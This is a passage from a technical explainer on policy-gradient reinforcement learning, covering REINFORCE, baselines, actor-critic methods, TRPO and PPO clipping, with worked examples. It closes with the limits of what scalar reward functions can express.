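3. For each step, change the parameters by θ ← θ + α × γᵗ × Gₜ × d ln π(aₜ | sₜ)/dθ.
4. Discard the episode and play another.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls the result an unbiased sample of the gradient, which means single estimates may be far off but their average is correct. The factor γᵗ appears because J measures the return from the start of the episode. Sutton and Barto credit Philip Thomas with first noticing in 2014 that discounted tasks need this factor.

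For a softmax policy, ln π(a | s) is the preference for action a minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the preferences. Its derivative is 1 − π(a | s) with respect to the preference for the chosen action a, and −π(b | s) with respect to the preference for any other action b. A positive return therefore raises the chosen action's preference and lowers the others. The rise is larger for an action that the agent rarely chooses, which compensates for its less frequent updates. Otherwise, an action could come to dominate just because the agent already chose it often.

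### One update in room A

Suppose the agent always chooses "finish" in B, so it only has to learn the policy in A. "Take" then has a return of 1 and "go" a return of 4.5. Both preferences start at 0, which gives each action a probability of ½. The step size is 0.1.

If the agent chooses "take", its preference rises by 0.1 × 1 × ½ = 0.05 and the preference for "go" falls by 0.05. The probability of "take" increases from 0.5 to 0.525, although it is the worse action, because every return in the example is positive and REINFORCE therefore makes whichever action the agent chooses more likely. The policy improves only because "go" gets a larger increase when the agent chooses it. In that case, the preference for "go" rises by 0.225 and the probability of "take" falls to 0.389.

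The agent can correct this by subtracting a reference value b, called a baseline, from the return. An action then becomes more likely only if its return is above the baseline. A natural choice for b is the state value, which is (1 + 4.5)/2 = 2.75 here. The return of 1 from "take" is 1.75 below the baseline, so the preference for "take" falls by 0.1 × 1.75 × ½ = 0.0875 and the preference for "go" rises by the same amount. The probability of "take" falls to about 0.456. If the agent chooses "go" instead, the return is 1.75 above the baseline, and the update is the same.

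| Action chosen | Return | Gradient estimate for "go", no baseline | Gradient estimate for "go", baseline 2.75 | New probability of "take", no baseline | New probability of "take", baseline 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | 1 | −0.5 | 0.875 | 0.525 | 0.456 |
| go | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.875 | 0.389 | 0.456 |

The average gradient estimate for "go" is the same with and without the baseline. Without it, the average is ½ × (−0.5) + ½ × 2.25 = 0.875. This is also the true gradient, because the expected return is 1 + 3.5p when p is the probability of "go", and p rises by a quarter of any small increase in the preference. Without the baseline, each estimate is 1.375 away from the average, so the variance is 1.375², or about 1.89, compared with 0 when the baseline is used.

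### Why a baseline adds no bias

A baseline may depend on the state but not on the action. Subtracting b(s) from the return changes the average update in state s by minus

Σ π(a | s) × b(s) × d ln π(a | s)/dθ

By the log-derivative identity, π(a | s) × d ln π(a | s)/dθ is just dπ(a | s)/dθ. The baseline is the same for every action, so it can move outside the sum:

b(s) × Σ dπ(a | s)/dθ = b(s) × d/dθ [ Σ π(a | s) ] = b(s) × d/dθ [ 1 ] = 0

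The probabilities always add up to 1, so increases and decreases cancel. For the same reason, the agent can ignore rewards from before an action, which are already fixed when it chooses.

The proof fails if the baseline depends on the action. For example, with a baseline of 1 for "take" and 4.5 for "go", every update in room A would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing. Williams therefore requires that a baseline estimate not depend on the current action or its reward. An average of earlier rewards meets this condition.

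Sutton and Barto tested a baseline on the corridor with the swapped square, using a single learned number because the squares look the same to the agent. With this baseline, REINFORCE could use a step size 16 times as large and learned much faster. When an agent can tell states apart, the baseline should vary with the state, because a return of 3 may be excellent in one state and poor in another.

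The state value does not always minimise the variance. In room A, the variance is 0 when the baseline is the average of the two returns weighted with their probabilities swapped. If the agent chooses "go" 80% of the time, that baseline is 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.7, while the state value is 3.8. The variance is then about 0.71 with the state value as the baseline and 0.46 with no baseline. However, with the state value as the baseline, every update favours the better action, which Williams points out is true of any baseline between the two returns. Williams also reports that in simulations by Peter Dayan, learning was only slightly faster with the minimum-variance baseline than with the average reward. The minimum-variance baseline is also harder to estimate.

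### What convergence results guarantee

REINFORCE follows the gradient on average. Sutton and Barto explain that the expected return therefore improves if the steps are small enough, and that if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. Suppose an agent controls a torque, and the return has a low peak at a torque of 0 and a much higher one at 10. If the agent starts near 0 with a standard deviation of 1, it almost never tries a torque near 10, so its updates lead it to the lower peak.

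Softmax policies with a separate preference for every state and action have a stronger guarantee. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a theorem by Agarwal and colleagues showing that such policies converge to the best policy if the agent uses the exact gradient and a small enough constant step size.

Convergence may be extremely slow, however. In room A, the gradient for "go" is 3.5p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, raising the probability of "go" from 0.1 to 0.5 takes about 20 steps, but raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 1,450.

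Having more states can make this worse. Suppose the agent also has to learn what to do in B and at first chooses "finish" there less than about 5% of the time. "Go" is then worth less than 1, so the gradient in A favours "take". The agent visits B less often as a result, which slows down learning to finish. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* also describes environments in which softmax policy gradient needs at least

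(c₁/α) × |𝒮|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring every state value within 0.15 of the best possible. Here |𝒮| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The number of states has an exponent that itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ).

The natural policy gradient avoids this slowdown by rescaling the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For a softmax table, it adds a multiple of the advantage, Q − V, to each preference, without multiplying by the action's probability. The advantage of "go" is about 3.5 when the agent almost never chooses it, so its preference rises quickly. With exact gradients and a large enough step size, the bound on the number of steps does not depend on how many states or actions there are.

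Another remedy is to reward the policy for staying random. The agent maximises the return plus τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness that is 0 when the choice is certain and about 0.69 for a fair coin flip. Here τ is a number the designer chooses, not an episode. The resulting policy is slightly worse. With τ = 1, and "finish" still fixed in B, the policy that maximises this sum chooses "go" in room A only 97% of the time.

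In March 2026, Rawat still listed the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular setting as a weakness of reinforcement learning. In May, *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extended such a guarantee beyond that setting for policies trained with an entropy term. It analyses a continuous-time version of the method, in which the parameters follow the gradient smoothly instead of in steps.

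### Convergence from samples

A real agent has only noisy samples of the gradient, and an unlucky run of samples could make it stop trying the best action. Williams discusses a version of REINFORCE that adjusts the probability of an action directly instead of through preferences. With a step size of 0.1, each "take" in room A would multiply the probability of "go" by 0.9. After 100 "takes" in a row, that probability would fall from 0.5 to about 0.00001. About one agent in 360 would never choose "go", even though the average update always favours it. Williams conjectured that other versions of REINFORCE might also have a small chance of settling on an inferior action.

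With softmax preferences, by contrast, the probability of "go" is still about 5% after 100 "takes" in a row without a baseline, and about 0.5% after 1,000. Because it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, the agent is certain to try "go" again eventually. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used this kind of slow decline to prove that softmax learning from samples converges to the best policy with probability 1 in problems with a single state. The step size can stay constant because the updates become less noisy as progress slows. The expected shortfall in reward falls in proportion to 1/t.

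*Small steps no more* (2025) proves convergence for any constant step size, however large. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the single-state result to preferences that are linear functions of shared parameters, under conditions on how the actions' features relate.

### Why long episodes are noisy

These single-state results leave out the main practical difficulty, assigning credit within a long episode. After a win at chess, REINFORCE makes every move the program played more likely, including any blunders, and updates from other games have to correct the error. Williams found the episodic version especially slow and attributed this to its spreading credit evenly over all past steps.

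Suppose an episode consists of 101 decisions, with no discounting. At each one, the agent chooses with equal probability between an action that earns +1 and one that earns −1, and no decision affects any other. The true gradient for the better action at the first decision is 0.5. But REINFORCE weights the first action by the whole return, which includes 100 random rewards from later decisions. These add 100/4 = 25 to the variance of the estimate, so its standard deviation is 5, ten times the gradient. The agent would have to average 10,000 episodes to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the gradient.

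A state-value baseline does not help in this example because the expected return is already 0 and the noise comes from what happens after the action. Sutton and colleagues observed that REINFORCE learns much more slowly than methods that use value functions, and concluded that a learned value function seems essential for fast learning. With such a function, the agent could bootstrap instead of adding up the 100 later rewards.

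## Actor-critic methods and limits on each update

An actor-critic method combines a policy gradient with a learned value function. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic is the value function, usually a neural network, which estimates the expected return from each state. These estimates let the agent judge an action after a single step instead of waiting for the episode to end.

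### The advantage

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the agent tosses a fair coin in both rooms and γ = 0.9, room A has a value of 2.04, "go" is worth 3.08 and "take" is worth 1. The advantages of "go" and "take" are therefore 1.04 and −1.04. Weighting each policy update by the advantage means using the state value as the baseline, which adds no bias. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that this choice gives almost the lowest possible variance.

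The agent can estimate the advantage with the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). If the critic is exact, the average of r + γV(s′) over the possible next states is Q(s, a), so the average error is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). For "go", the error is 0 + 0.9 × 3.42 − 2.04, or about 1.04.

In the earlier example with 101 independent decisions, an exact critic would remove all the noise from the gradient estimate. Every state value there is 0, so the temporal-difference error is the reward for the current decision.

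However, a critic that is still learning can bias the actor's updates. If it gives room B a value of 0, the error for "go" is −V(A) and the error for "take" is 1 − V(A), so "take" looks better by 1 and the average update makes it more likely. Collecting more episodes reduces variance but does not remove this bias. Schulman and colleagues warn that bias can prevent convergence or lead to a policy that is not even a local optimum.

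### Generalised advantage estimation

The agent can rely less on the critic by including more real rewards. Generalised advantage estimation does this by adding up the errors from later steps, with weights that shrink:

estimated advantage = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

Here δ₁ is the error at the current step, δ₂ is the error at the next step, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. With λ = 0, only the first error counts. With λ = 1, the critic's estimates for all later states cancel out, leaving the observed return minus V(s).

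Suppose the critic has roughly correct values of 2 for room A and 3 for room B. The agent goes to B, comes back and takes the reward of 1. The three errors are

- "go": 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7
- "back": 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2
- "take": 1 + 0 − 2 = −1

With λ = 0.5, each further step multiplies the weight by 0.45. The estimated advantage of the first action is 0.7 − 0.45 × 1.2 − 0.2025 × 1, or about −0.04. If the agent instead finishes as soon as it reaches B, the second error is 5 − 3 = 2 and the estimate is 0.7 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.6.

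| λ | Estimate for "go" after "go, back, take" | Estimate for "go" after "go, finish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | −0.93 | 2.32 |
| 1 | −1.19 | 2.50 |

The true advantage is 1.04. With λ = 0, the estimate is the same in both episodes, but it is too low because the critic undervalues room B. With λ = 1, the estimate varies widely with what the agent does after "go". Its average over many episodes is about 1.08. The difference from 1.04 comes only from the critic's value for room A, which acts as a baseline and does not bias the gradient.

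Schulman and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. A two-legged robot with 10 powered joints learned a stable run from the equivalent of 5.8 days of experience. The best values of λ for this task were between 0.96 and 0.99. They found that λ = 0 caused too much bias. When the robot had to stand up from the ground, though, λ = 1 did about as well as 0.96.

Their algorithm updates the actor before fitting the critic to the new data. If the critic first learned to predict those data perfectly, every temporal-difference error would be 0 and the actor would learn nothing from them.

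### A2C

Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran several copies of an agent in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. The agents are usually in different situations, so together they produce more varied data than one agent would, without needing a replay memory. Running them in parallel made training more stable. The actor-critic version beat the best Atari results of the time after half as much training time, using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor.

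In that version, called A3C, each copy updates the shared network whenever it is ready. Advantage actor-critic, or A2C, waits for all the copies and makes one update from their combined data. Each copy runs for a fixed number of steps, adds up its rewards and uses the critic to estimate the rest of the return. Subtracting the critic's estimate for the starting state gives the advantage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues found in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) that A2C performed as well as A3C or better.

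### Why a large step is risky

In supervised learning, a step that is too large makes the network worse but leaves the labelled examples unchanged, so later steps can correct it. In reinforcement learning, the worse policy also collects the next data. If an update lowers the probability of "go" to 0.1%, the agent enters room B only about once in a thousand episodes, and neither the actor nor the critic learns much about the reward of 5. As shown earlier, recovering from such a low probability is slow even with exact gradients.

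The agent also can't reliably predict the effect of a large change from old data. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use a prediction called a surrogate objective:

predicted return = old return + Σ d(s) Σ π_new(a | s) × A(s, a)

The sums run over states and actions. The visits d(s) and the advantages A(s, a) both come from the old policy, so the formula leaves out how the new policy changes them.

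This hardly matters when the change is small. The agent that tosses a coin in each room has a return of 2.04 from room A. If it starts choosing "go" in A and "back" in B 55% of the time, the surrogate predicts 2.08 and the true return is 2.07. If it chooses them every time, the surrogate predicts 2.45, but the agent walks between the rooms forever and its return is 0. "Go" had a high advantage only because the old policy finished half the time it was in B.

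### KL divergence and TRPO

An algorithm that limits each update needs a measure of how much the policy has changed. The size of the change in the parameters is a poor measure, because a small change in one parameter may alter the behaviour more than a large change in another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the action probabilities themselves. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) gives the formula for one state:

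KL = Σ π_old(a | s) × ln( π_old(a | s) / π_new(a | s) )

KL divergence roughly measures how surprising the old policy's actions would be to someone who expected the new policy. It is 0 if the two policies are identical and large if the new policy almost never takes an action that the old one often took. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, changing the probabilities to 60% and 40% gives a KL divergence of about 0.02, and changing them to 99% and 1% gives about 1.6.

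Schulman, Levine and colleagues proved that the true return of the new policy is at least

surrogate − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), where C = 4γM / (1 − γ)²

and M is the size of the largest advantage. If each update maximises this lower bound, and the advantages are exact, the return can never fall. The reason is that keeping the old policy makes the bound equal to the old return, so the maximum is at least that high.

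The guarantee is too conservative to use directly. In the two-room example, C is about 570. The change to 55% has a KL divergence of about 0.005, so the penalty is about 2.9, while the predicted gain is 0.04. With γ = 0.99, C would be a hundred times larger for the same M.

Trust region policy optimisation, or TRPO, therefore replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence below a fixed number, which was 0.01 in the 2015 robot experiments. If a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, this limit allows one update to raise the probability of either action to about 57%. The set of policies within the limit is the trust region. TRPO moves in the same direction as the natural policy gradient, but sets the length of each step to stay within the limit.

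With these changes, the proof that the return never falls no longer applies. TRPO limits the average divergence instead of the largest, and its estimates of the advantages contain errors that the proof ignored. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved the weaker guarantee that a limit on the average divergence bounds how much worse the policy can get in one update.

In the 2015 experiments, TRPO learned to control a simulated swimmer, hopper and walker. The natural policy gradient with a fixed step size learned to control the swimmer, but never got the hopper or walker to move forward. On Atari games, TRPO slightly beat the 2013 version of DQN on Enduro, but scored 11 on Breakout, far below DQN's score. TRPO's Atari scores came from single runs, and Schulman and colleagues note that results varied substantially between runs.

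### PPO and its clipped objective

TRPO needs a fairly complicated calculation for each update and doesn't work with networks that share parameters between the actor and the critic. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses ordinary gradient steps instead. It gathers a batch of data with the current policy, estimates the advantages, and passes over the batch several times before discarding it.

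As the policy changes during these passes, PPO tracks the probability ratio for each action in the batch:

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The ratio starts at 1. If "go" had a probability of 0.5 when the agent chose it and now has 0.75, its ratio is 1.5. The surrogate objective, apart from a constant, is the average of ρ × A. Maximising it without a limit would keep pushing up the ratios of actions with positive advantages. PPO maximises this instead:

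L = average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A )

The clip function leaves ρ unchanged if it lies between 1 − c and 1 + c, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. The clip range c is typically 0.2.

With a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of +1, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, which doesn't change if the ratio changes slightly, so the gradient is 0. The action has already become much more likely, and this term doesn't increase its probability further.

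With an advantage of −1, the two terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped term, −1.5, so the gradient remains and pushes the ratio back down. The policy has made a bad action more likely, and clipping here would prevent the gradient from reversing that change. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) sets out all the cases, which the table illustrates for ratios of 1.5 and 0.5.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
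|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | vanishes |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers the ratio |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises the ratio |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | vanishes |

Clipping does not guarantee that the ratio stays within the range. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out that every ratio is 1 at the first gradient step on a batch, so clipping has no effect on that step and it can overshoot. The largest ratios they measured during training consistently exceeded the limit.

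### Clipping, penalties and no limit

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared clipping with two kinds of KL penalty and with no limit. A fixed penalty subtracts a constant multiple of the KL divergence from the objective. An adaptive penalty doubles the multiplier if the policy has changed much more than a target amount and halves it if the policy has changed much less.

The agents trained on seven simulated robot tasks for a million steps, with three runs per task. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

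| Objective | Average score at the best setting | Range over the settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 0.82 (c = 0.2) | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| No limit | −0.39 | – |

The score without a limit is negative mainly because the agent did far worse than random on one task, a running robot called half cheetah. The gap between clipping and the penalties is much smaller, and some clipping settings scored lower than the best penalties.

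"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared PPO on 49 Atari games with A2C and with ACER, an actor-critic method that uses a replay memory. Average reward over the whole of training, which favors fast learning, was highest for PPO in 30 games, for ACER in 18 and for A2C in one. Average reward over the last 100 episodes, which reflects final performance, was highest for ACER in 28 games and for PPO in 19.

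### How much depends on the implementation

Engstrom and colleagues found nine features in the standard PPO program that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the program rescales rewards, gradually lowers the learning rate and sets the initial weights in a particular way. To separate the effects of these details from those of the algorithm, they trained PPO and TRPO with and without them, averaging each result over at least 80 agents. They also trained PPO without clipping.

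| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On all three tasks, adding the details to either algorithm raised the score more than switching from TRPO to PPO without them. TRPO with the details beat PPO on the humanoid.

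Rawat summarises the last row as showing that PPO without clipping performs indistinguishably from the full algorithm. That is fair for the humanoid, but PPO without clipping scored clearly lower on the walker. The agents without clipping also had their own tuned settings, including policy learning rates four to eight times smaller than standard PPO's. The smaller steps may have partly substituted for clipping. In the 2017 comparison, the agents with no limit on their updates kept the same general settings as the others, which could help explain why they failed so badly.

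Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues tested more than 50 design choices by training over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots (*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, 2020). PPO's objective did better than the alternatives on four of the five robots. The plain policy gradient was among the worst, probably because it cannot handle data from an older version of the policy. They concluded that some limit on how much the policy changes is crucial for learning from few samples.

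They also found large effects from choices that papers rarely mention. Shrinking the initial weights in the policy's last layer raised performance on the humanoid by 66%, because the agent's first actions were then small and centred on zero. Separate networks for the actor and the critic worked better than a shared one on four of the five robots. Clipping the changes in the critic's estimates, one of the nine features in the standard program, made performance worse.

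Rawat thinks the most important detail is how the program handles time limits. When a robot falls over, the episode ends and the next state has a value of 0. When a timer stops the episode, the robot could have continued, so the critic should still estimate the value of the next state. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step with γ = 0.99, so its state is worth 100. If the program treats the time limit as a real ending, the critic's target for the last step is 1 instead of 100, and bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states.

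### Differences between PPO programs

Such details also make published results hard to reproduce. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five widely used PPO programs on 56 Atari games with matching settings. Three beat the human score in half their runs, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%.

Even the three better programs differed significantly in nine games. One cause was the limit on episode length, which was higher in the original program than in the other two. In Atlantis, the original program averaged about 2.1 million points with its own limit and about 850,000 with the lower one. Matching the limits removed the significant differences in three of the nine games, but the causes in the other six remained unknown.

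Hundal and colleagues also repeated three experiments from an earlier study of a different actor-critic algorithm, using another program for that algorithm, and two of the three conclusions changed. The researchers identified 23 papers that had treated different programs for one algorithm as interchangeable.

### Recent work on clipping and critics

Researchers still disagree about what clipping contributes. Colletti and Holzinger show that a KL term with a separate multiplier for each sample can reproduce the gradient of PPO's clipped objective exactly. The multiplier is 0 except where clipping removes the gradient, and there it is set to cancel the gradient. On five simulated robots, the two versions had indistinguishable learning curves. The usual KL penalty differs from this term because it has one multiplier for all samples. For clipped actions with a positive advantage, the per-sample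 multiplier is negative, so the term has the opposite sign from an ordinary penalty.

*Directional-Clamp PPO* (2025) describes two attempts to improve PPO's clip, one that loosens it and one that tightens it, and suggests that the better choice depends on the task and settings. It argues that both overlook cases in which the policy has moved the wrong way, such as a ratio of 1.5 with an advantage of −1, and that handling these cases differently can significantly improve PPO.

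Another weakness is that PPO checks the probability ratio only for actions in the batch. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the probabilities of other actions can still drift. For example, an update might change the probabilities of three actions from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.59 and 0.01. If the agent sampled only the first action, the ratio PPO checks is still 1.

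Clipping has also become the dominant approach in reinforcement learning for language models, according to *BandPO* (2026). It may have little effect if the updates are already small. In the experiments of *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), low learning rates and a KL penalty kept the ratios between 0.95 and 1.05, so clipping almost never took effect. Some methods for language models also drop the critic and instead compare several answers to the same prompt.

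The theory of PPO still lags behind its use. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) analyses an actor, a critic and clipping together. Clipping limits the updates but also biases their direction, and the ratio for a single action doesn't account for changes in which states the agent visits. The analysis therefore also uses a KL limit that stops the passes over a batch early, which keeps most ratios near 1 and makes clipping less frequent. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026) still describes the benefits of clipping as "not well understood theoretically". It bounds the number of samples that a simplified PPO needs, but assumes that each round of optimisation comes close enough to the best policy for its batch.

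## What a reward function can express

Every method described so far takes the reward as given and searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. Anyone who applies one to a real task assumes that a reward can represent what they want. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a good way to think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal (reward)", where a scalar is a single number.

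The reward hypothesis is only the claim that a suitable reward exists. Whether a person can write that reward down and whether an agent can learn from it are separate questions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the game score is a suitable reward for the goal of scoring highly, and it was already written, but DQN learned nothing from it. For a household robot, even writing the reward is hard, because the designer would have to decide how bad a scuffed wall is compared with a dropped fork. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) takes this example from Michael Littman.

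### Five axioms

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis is true of. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Because chance plays a part, the preferences also cover lotteries, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. A reward can represent the preferences if they satisfy five axioms:

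- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference counts as an answer, but having no view does not.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, even if the coin is biased.
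- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each history, such that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility.

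A utility function is nearly a reward already. If the reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility, the total reward equals the utility of the whole history. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and computing it could take a complete memory of the past. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. Let t be a step and let h₁ and h₂ be two histories that could follow it. The axiom requires

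u(t, h₁) − u(t, h₂) = γ(t) × [ u(h₁) − u(h₂) ]

Rearranging shows that u(t, h) − γ(t) × u(h) is the same number for every h. It depends only on the step t, so it can serve as the reward r(t):

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This is the earlier formula for the return, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step.

Bowling and colleagues also prove that no such reward exists for a goal that breaks any of the axioms. They provide a version of the theorem that the proof checker Lean can verify. Whether the reward hypothesis holds then depends on whether reasonable goals satisfy the axioms.

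### Goals that break the axioms

Completeness fails for anyone who thinks some values, such as justice and mercy, cannot be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals that involve incomparable values.

Limits on risk can break independence. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible while keeping the probability of a collision at or below 1%. Plan A makes 10 deliveries with no risk, and plan B makes 20 with a 2% risk. Plan A is better because plan B exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot first tosses a fair coin and stays in the depot on tails. Plan B's risk falls to 1%, which is within the limit, and it averages 10 deliveries to plan A's 5. Plan B is now better, although under independence the coin toss should not change which plan is better.

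If the designer accepts no risk of collision, continuity fails. Twenty safe deliveries are better than ten, and ten are better than a collision. But no lottery between twenty safe deliveries and a collision is exactly as good as ten safe deliveries, because any chance of a collision makes the lottery worse.

A defender of the hypothesis could replace the limit with a penalty. If a collision subtracts as much reward as 1,000 deliveries add, a 2% risk of collision lowers the expected reward by 20 deliveries' worth, and plan B is no longer attractive. But this changes the goal, because the robot would now accept any risk for enough deliveries. Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on whether people hold absolute limits. Most people who drive to work accept a small risk of death for a modest benefit.

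Wanting predictable results can break the fifth axiom. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of either 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5. If the designer dislikes variation enough, the agent should choose whichever reward it did not get the first time, so that the total is always 1. The right choice then depends on the past, which is never necessary with an ordinary reward.

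### The same side in both corridors

A reward function also cannot express some tasks that involve no risk or uncertainty. Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two corridors, and its designer wants it to keep to the same side in both, whether left or right. Abel and colleagues give a similar example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

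Two policies are acceptable here, left–left and right–right. Suppose some reward, depending only on the current corridor and the side the robot chooses, made both optimal.

1. Left–left is optimal, so "left" has the highest action value in each corridor.
2. Right–right is optimal, so "right" has the highest action value in each corridor.
3. "Left" and "right" are therefore tied in both corridors.
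4. Any policy that always picks an action with the highest value is optimal, so left–right and right–left are optimal too.

No reward of this kind can therefore make the acceptable policies optimal and the others not.

Allowing the acceptable policies to have different returns, as long as both returns are higher than those of the mixed policies, does not help. The robot's choice of side does not affect where it goes next, so its return is the sum of a contribution from the first corridor and one from the second. Left–left and right–right together contain the same four contributions as left–right and right–left together, so the two pairs have equal total returns. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher returns than the mixed ones.

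To check how often a task has no suitable reward, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion rose as the acceptable policies became less alike.

When a suitable reward exists, linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find it efficiently. A policy's expected return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to collect it. The requirement that one policy have a higher expected return than another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming can find rewards that satisfy all these inequalities or show that none exist. The designer has to know the environment to do this. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments, but no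 single reward that works in both.

How much the limits of reward functions matter depends on what counts as a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if the task is one particular deterministic policy, a suitable reward always exists. It is enough to give a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for all others. But Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

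### Adding memory to the state

One reply is that the robot's state should include the side it used in the previous corridor. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for using the same side again and 0 for changing. Both acceptable policies earn 1 at every step after the first, and policies that mix sides earn nothing. Adding the first reward to the state similarly works for the agent that should avoid variation.

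This reply is sound, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of facts added to the state, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Partly for this reason, Abel and colleagues study only rewards that don't depend on history.

Memory also fixes only failures of the fifth axiom. The delivery robot's risk limit violates the independence axiom, so no utility function represents it, and even a reward that used the entire history could not express it. Skalse and Abate prove that ordinary rewards usually cannot express another kind of task, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". This instruction concerns what the agent could do, which a record of what it did may not show.

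### One number or several

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go further than the reward hypothesis and propose that intelligence itself can arise from maximising reward, because pursuing even a simple goal in a rich environment requires many abilities. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They also cite AlphaZero, a program that learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a reward that was 0 until the end of the game.

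*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that most real decisions involve several conflicting objectives, and that weighted sums of those objectives cannot produce every reasonable compromise. It was replying to Silver and colleagues, who had said that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

Suppose one policy for a taxi scores 10 for safety and 0 for punctuality, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. If safety has weight w and punctuality has weight 1 − w, the policies' weighted scores are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third policy. A designer who cares most about the worse of the two scores would choose the third. Tossing a coin between the first two policies would average 5 for both safety and punctuality, but every journey would score 0 for one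 or the other.

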